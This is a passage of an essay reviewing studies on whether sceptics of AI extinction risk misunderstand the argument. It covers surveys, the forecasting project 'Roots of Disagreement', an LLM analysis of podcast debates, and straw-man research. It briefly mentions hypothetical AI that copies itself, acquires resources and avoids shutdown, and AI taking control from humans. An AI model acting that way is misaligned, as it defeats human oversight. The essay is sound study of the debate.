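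Field also tested this more directly by giving each participant one of four short readings at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. None of the readings clearly changed people's opinions. Field takes this as a sign that the experts have firm and coherent worldviews, but the experiment was too small to tell. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each one. Comparing the final answers of two groups that size would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on a five-point scale, which is probably a bigger change than five minutes' reading would produce.

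Some written answers suggest misunderstanding. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one person mentioned the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films. If this person thought safety researchers believe this, they misunderstood those researchers. But they may have meant the general public, many of whom do make this mistake.

### An hour with Nate Soares

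*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what happened when people heard a longer explanation. Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections gathered from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions too. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

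The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The explanation moved the people who knew least, as we would expect if ignorance causes scepticism. But before the event, people who had heard less about the subject weren't significantly more sceptical than the others. The average estimate of about 50 percent also suggests that few critics were in the room. The median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent on a similar question.

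The study had no control group, and the speaker helped write it. Nobody asked the participants what they thought the argument was, so Soares may have persuaded the newcomers without correcting any misunderstanding. They may have had no previous opinion about it.

Another recent survey is larger but gives even less evidence about misunderstanding. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if things continue as usual. However, the examples of a catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, so an expert could agree with these estimates and still think extinction by AI is absurd.

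### Eight weeks with the other side

A better test would take people who reject the argument, make sure they understand it, and see whether they still reject it. The Forecasting Research Institute did something close to this in April and May 2023. In its forecasting tournament the year before, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent forecasting record, put it at 0.38 percent. Scott Alexander suggested that many of the tournament's participants hadn't really encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them.

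*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the follow-up, for which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, including safety researchers. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts. Participants debated online and had a call every two weeks with a member of the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

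| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start of project) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (end of project) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
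| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' estimates hardly changed, and arguments didn't cause all of the change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typing error.

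At the end, the researchers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants reported that sceptics think many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics gave much the same reasons. They also described the concerned group's case well, mentioning rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the incentives to be careless. At least two sceptics mentioned instrumental convergence, and one, summarising the concerned group's case, wrote that the sceptics had given no convincing answer to it.

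Their understanding wasn't perfect. Even after eight weeks of discussion, one sceptic, whom the report calls Claire, argued that AI was just as likely to become benevolent as malevolent, as if malice were the danger. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them. The researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched, which is less demanding than an ideological Turing test. Still, misunderstandings of this kind are unlikely to be the main cause of a gap between 0.12 and 20 percent.

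Rosenberg and colleagues trace the gap to four disagreements about the long term: how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everybody would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The second and third correspond to premises 3 and 4 of the standard argument, so the sceptics were disputing claims that proponents do make.

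The sceptics also weren't giving extinction a low probability just because they expected a few people to survive. Someone who thinks AI could kill billions of people but miss a few remote islands should think the deaths of 60 percent of humanity much more likely than extinction. The sceptics did think it more likely, but still gave it a probability of only 1 percent.

However, part of the gap may come from how the researchers defined catastrophe. They counted only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. This excludes a world in which billions of people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to machines, although that is part of long-term AI risk. The median sceptic also expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future, but about 400 years later than the median concerned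 participant. Not everyone would consider that a bad outcome, but the shared expectation suggests that the groups might have been closer if asked about losing control.

Events before 2030 seemed unlikely to settle much of the disagreement. One of the most useful questions was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". On average, the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, mostly because the concerned group would worry less if no such evidence appeared. In that case, their median estimate would fall from 25 percent to about 23 percent.

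These forecasts reflected a disagreement about evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the observation that humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction. If somebody found a solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it accepted, the median concerned participant would cut their estimate from 25 percent to 2 percent, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs.

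This is good evidence that people can understand the argument fairly well and still reject it. It is much weaker evidence about critics in general, because the organisers chose sceptics who had explained their forecasts well and seemed collaborative, then paid them to study the other side. A columnist writing to a deadline has not done that kind of study. Pinker's complaint about long chains of abstract reasoning closely resembles what these sceptics said, but the resemblance doesn't show whether he describes each step correctly.

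### Where public arguments diverge

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what people say in public. They used language models to analyse 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with many well-known AI researchers and executives, released between 2018 and March 2026. Their method has four main steps:

1. The models summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects.
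2. They break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and label every premise as a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a value judgement or a definition. They also supply premises that the speaker seems to have assumed.
3. They compare every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one and look for claims that can't both be true.
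4. They separate "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled a root.

Two models do each task separately, and a third compares their work and decides on the final version.

Of the conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. In 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs that the models compared, the conclusions contradicted each other. For arguments about AI and human relationships, the figure was only 26 percent.

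| Type of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5% | about 4% |

On existential risk, the guests disagreed mostly about what AI will do and why, and comparatively little about values. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks well-behaved AI systems could restrain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks we would get no second chance.

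Two doctoral students checked 200 of the models' reconstructed arguments, accepted 196 without reservation, and found nothing invented. An earlier version of the system had done worse, with at least one student only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 reconstructions. But the students compared the reconstructions with summaries that language models had also written, so they could have missed mistakes in the summaries themselves. Their check also covered only the second step, not the later comparisons that produced the percentages in the table. For those, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another, which would not reveal mistakes the models shared.

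The premises the models supplied are a bigger problem. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, and the models filled these gaps on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. This charitable reading can turn a confused argument into a better one. If a guest attacked a straw man because they had confused two ideas, the reconstruction might remove the evidence of that confusion.

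The method can also mistake a straw man for a real disagreement. Six of the optimistic arguments claimed that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it was designed rather than evolved. This is close to Zador and LeCun's argument in Scientific American. If the models compared this argument with the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people, they might record a disagreement about causes. But a proponent could agree that AI has no evolved drives and still expect it to have dangerous goals. The study records what the speakers believe about AI but doesn't examine whether they described each other's views accurately, and most of them weren't answering each other anyway.

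### When does a straw man work?

Experiments on straw men in general help explain how misdescriptions could spread even if well-informed critics don't depend on them. In 2009 the psychologists Bizer, Kozak and Holterman found that straw men persuaded readers more when they had little motivation to think hard about the issue. A casual newspaper reader would therefore be easier to persuade this way than somebody who has spent 80 hours on the subject.

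Wording also affects whether people accept a straw man. *What makes a straw man acceptable?* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019) reports three experiments in French. In the first, a straw man was more acceptable when it distorted someone's reason than when it distorted their conclusion. Suppose somebody says that governments should regulate AI because it might escape our control. "So you want to ban computers" distorts the conclusion, while "So you think robots hate us" distorts the reason. If the result carries over to this debate, people should accept the second reply more easily. That reply is also much closer to what critics of AI risk tend to say.

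In the second experiment, straw men worked better when two claims simply appeared side by side than when the French word *puisque* ("since") linked them and marked one as the other person's view. A columnist who writes "Machines have no lust for power. There is nothing to fear" may therefore use a straw man more successfully than one who writes "Since you believe that machines lust for power". The first columnist is also harder to accuse of using one, because it is less clear that they have attributed the claim to anybody.

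In the third experiment, a straw man was more acceptable when it echoed what the speaker had explicitly said than when it echoed something implied. This may be one drawback of a memorable slogan, since a critic who distorts the words "everyone dies" at least starts from something proponents wrote.

Readers can sometimes detect a straw man, however. *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?* (Schumann, 2022) reports that participants in earlier experiments consistently agreed less with a speaker who misrepresented an opponent. In the paper's new experiments, participants also easily noticed that the two speakers disagreed. But a misrepresentation is easier to notice when you can see what the first speaker said, and newspaper readers usually can't.

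### How could someone count the straw men?

None of these studies measures how often critics of long-term AI risk misstate the case for it. Field measured familiarity, Rosenberg and colleagues worked with a small, carefully chosen group, and Koçak and colleagues compared people's views about AI. So proponents who say that *most* critics attack a straw man can't rely on these studies.

A study to test the claim might begin with a random sample of 200 articles, talks and posts that argue against long-term AI risk. Proponents shouldn't choose the sample, because they will remember the worst examples. For each item, the researchers would record what the critic attributes to proponents, whom the critic names and what the critic concludes. They would then look up what the people named had said before the item appeared.

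Two judges, one worried about AI and one sceptical, would independently apply the four conditions. They should record mismatch and dependence separately, because a critic can describe an argument badly and still have a good objection to it. Where the original is ambiguous, as MIRI's older writings are on specifying human values, the judges should record the ambiguity rather than force a verdict. If 60 of the 200 items were straw men, the estimate would be 30 percent, give or take about 6 points. The judges could then apply the same test to what proponents say about their critics.

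This would show how common straw men are, but not whether they keep people sceptical. To find that out, researchers could ask sceptics to explain the case for AI risk in their own words and estimate the probability of the risk. Proponents would judge which explanations were accurate. The researchers would then give a randomly chosen half of the sceptics a clear statement of the argument that corrected common mistakes, and the other half an unrelated text about AI. If misunderstanding is what keeps people sceptical, the statement should greatly change the estimates of those who had explained the argument wrongly and barely change the estimates of those who had explained it well. If it changed both groups' estimates equally, it would probably be persuading people in some other way.

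The experiment would need many more people than Field's. It would need about 350 people in each group to reliably detect a quarter-point difference on Field's five-point scale.
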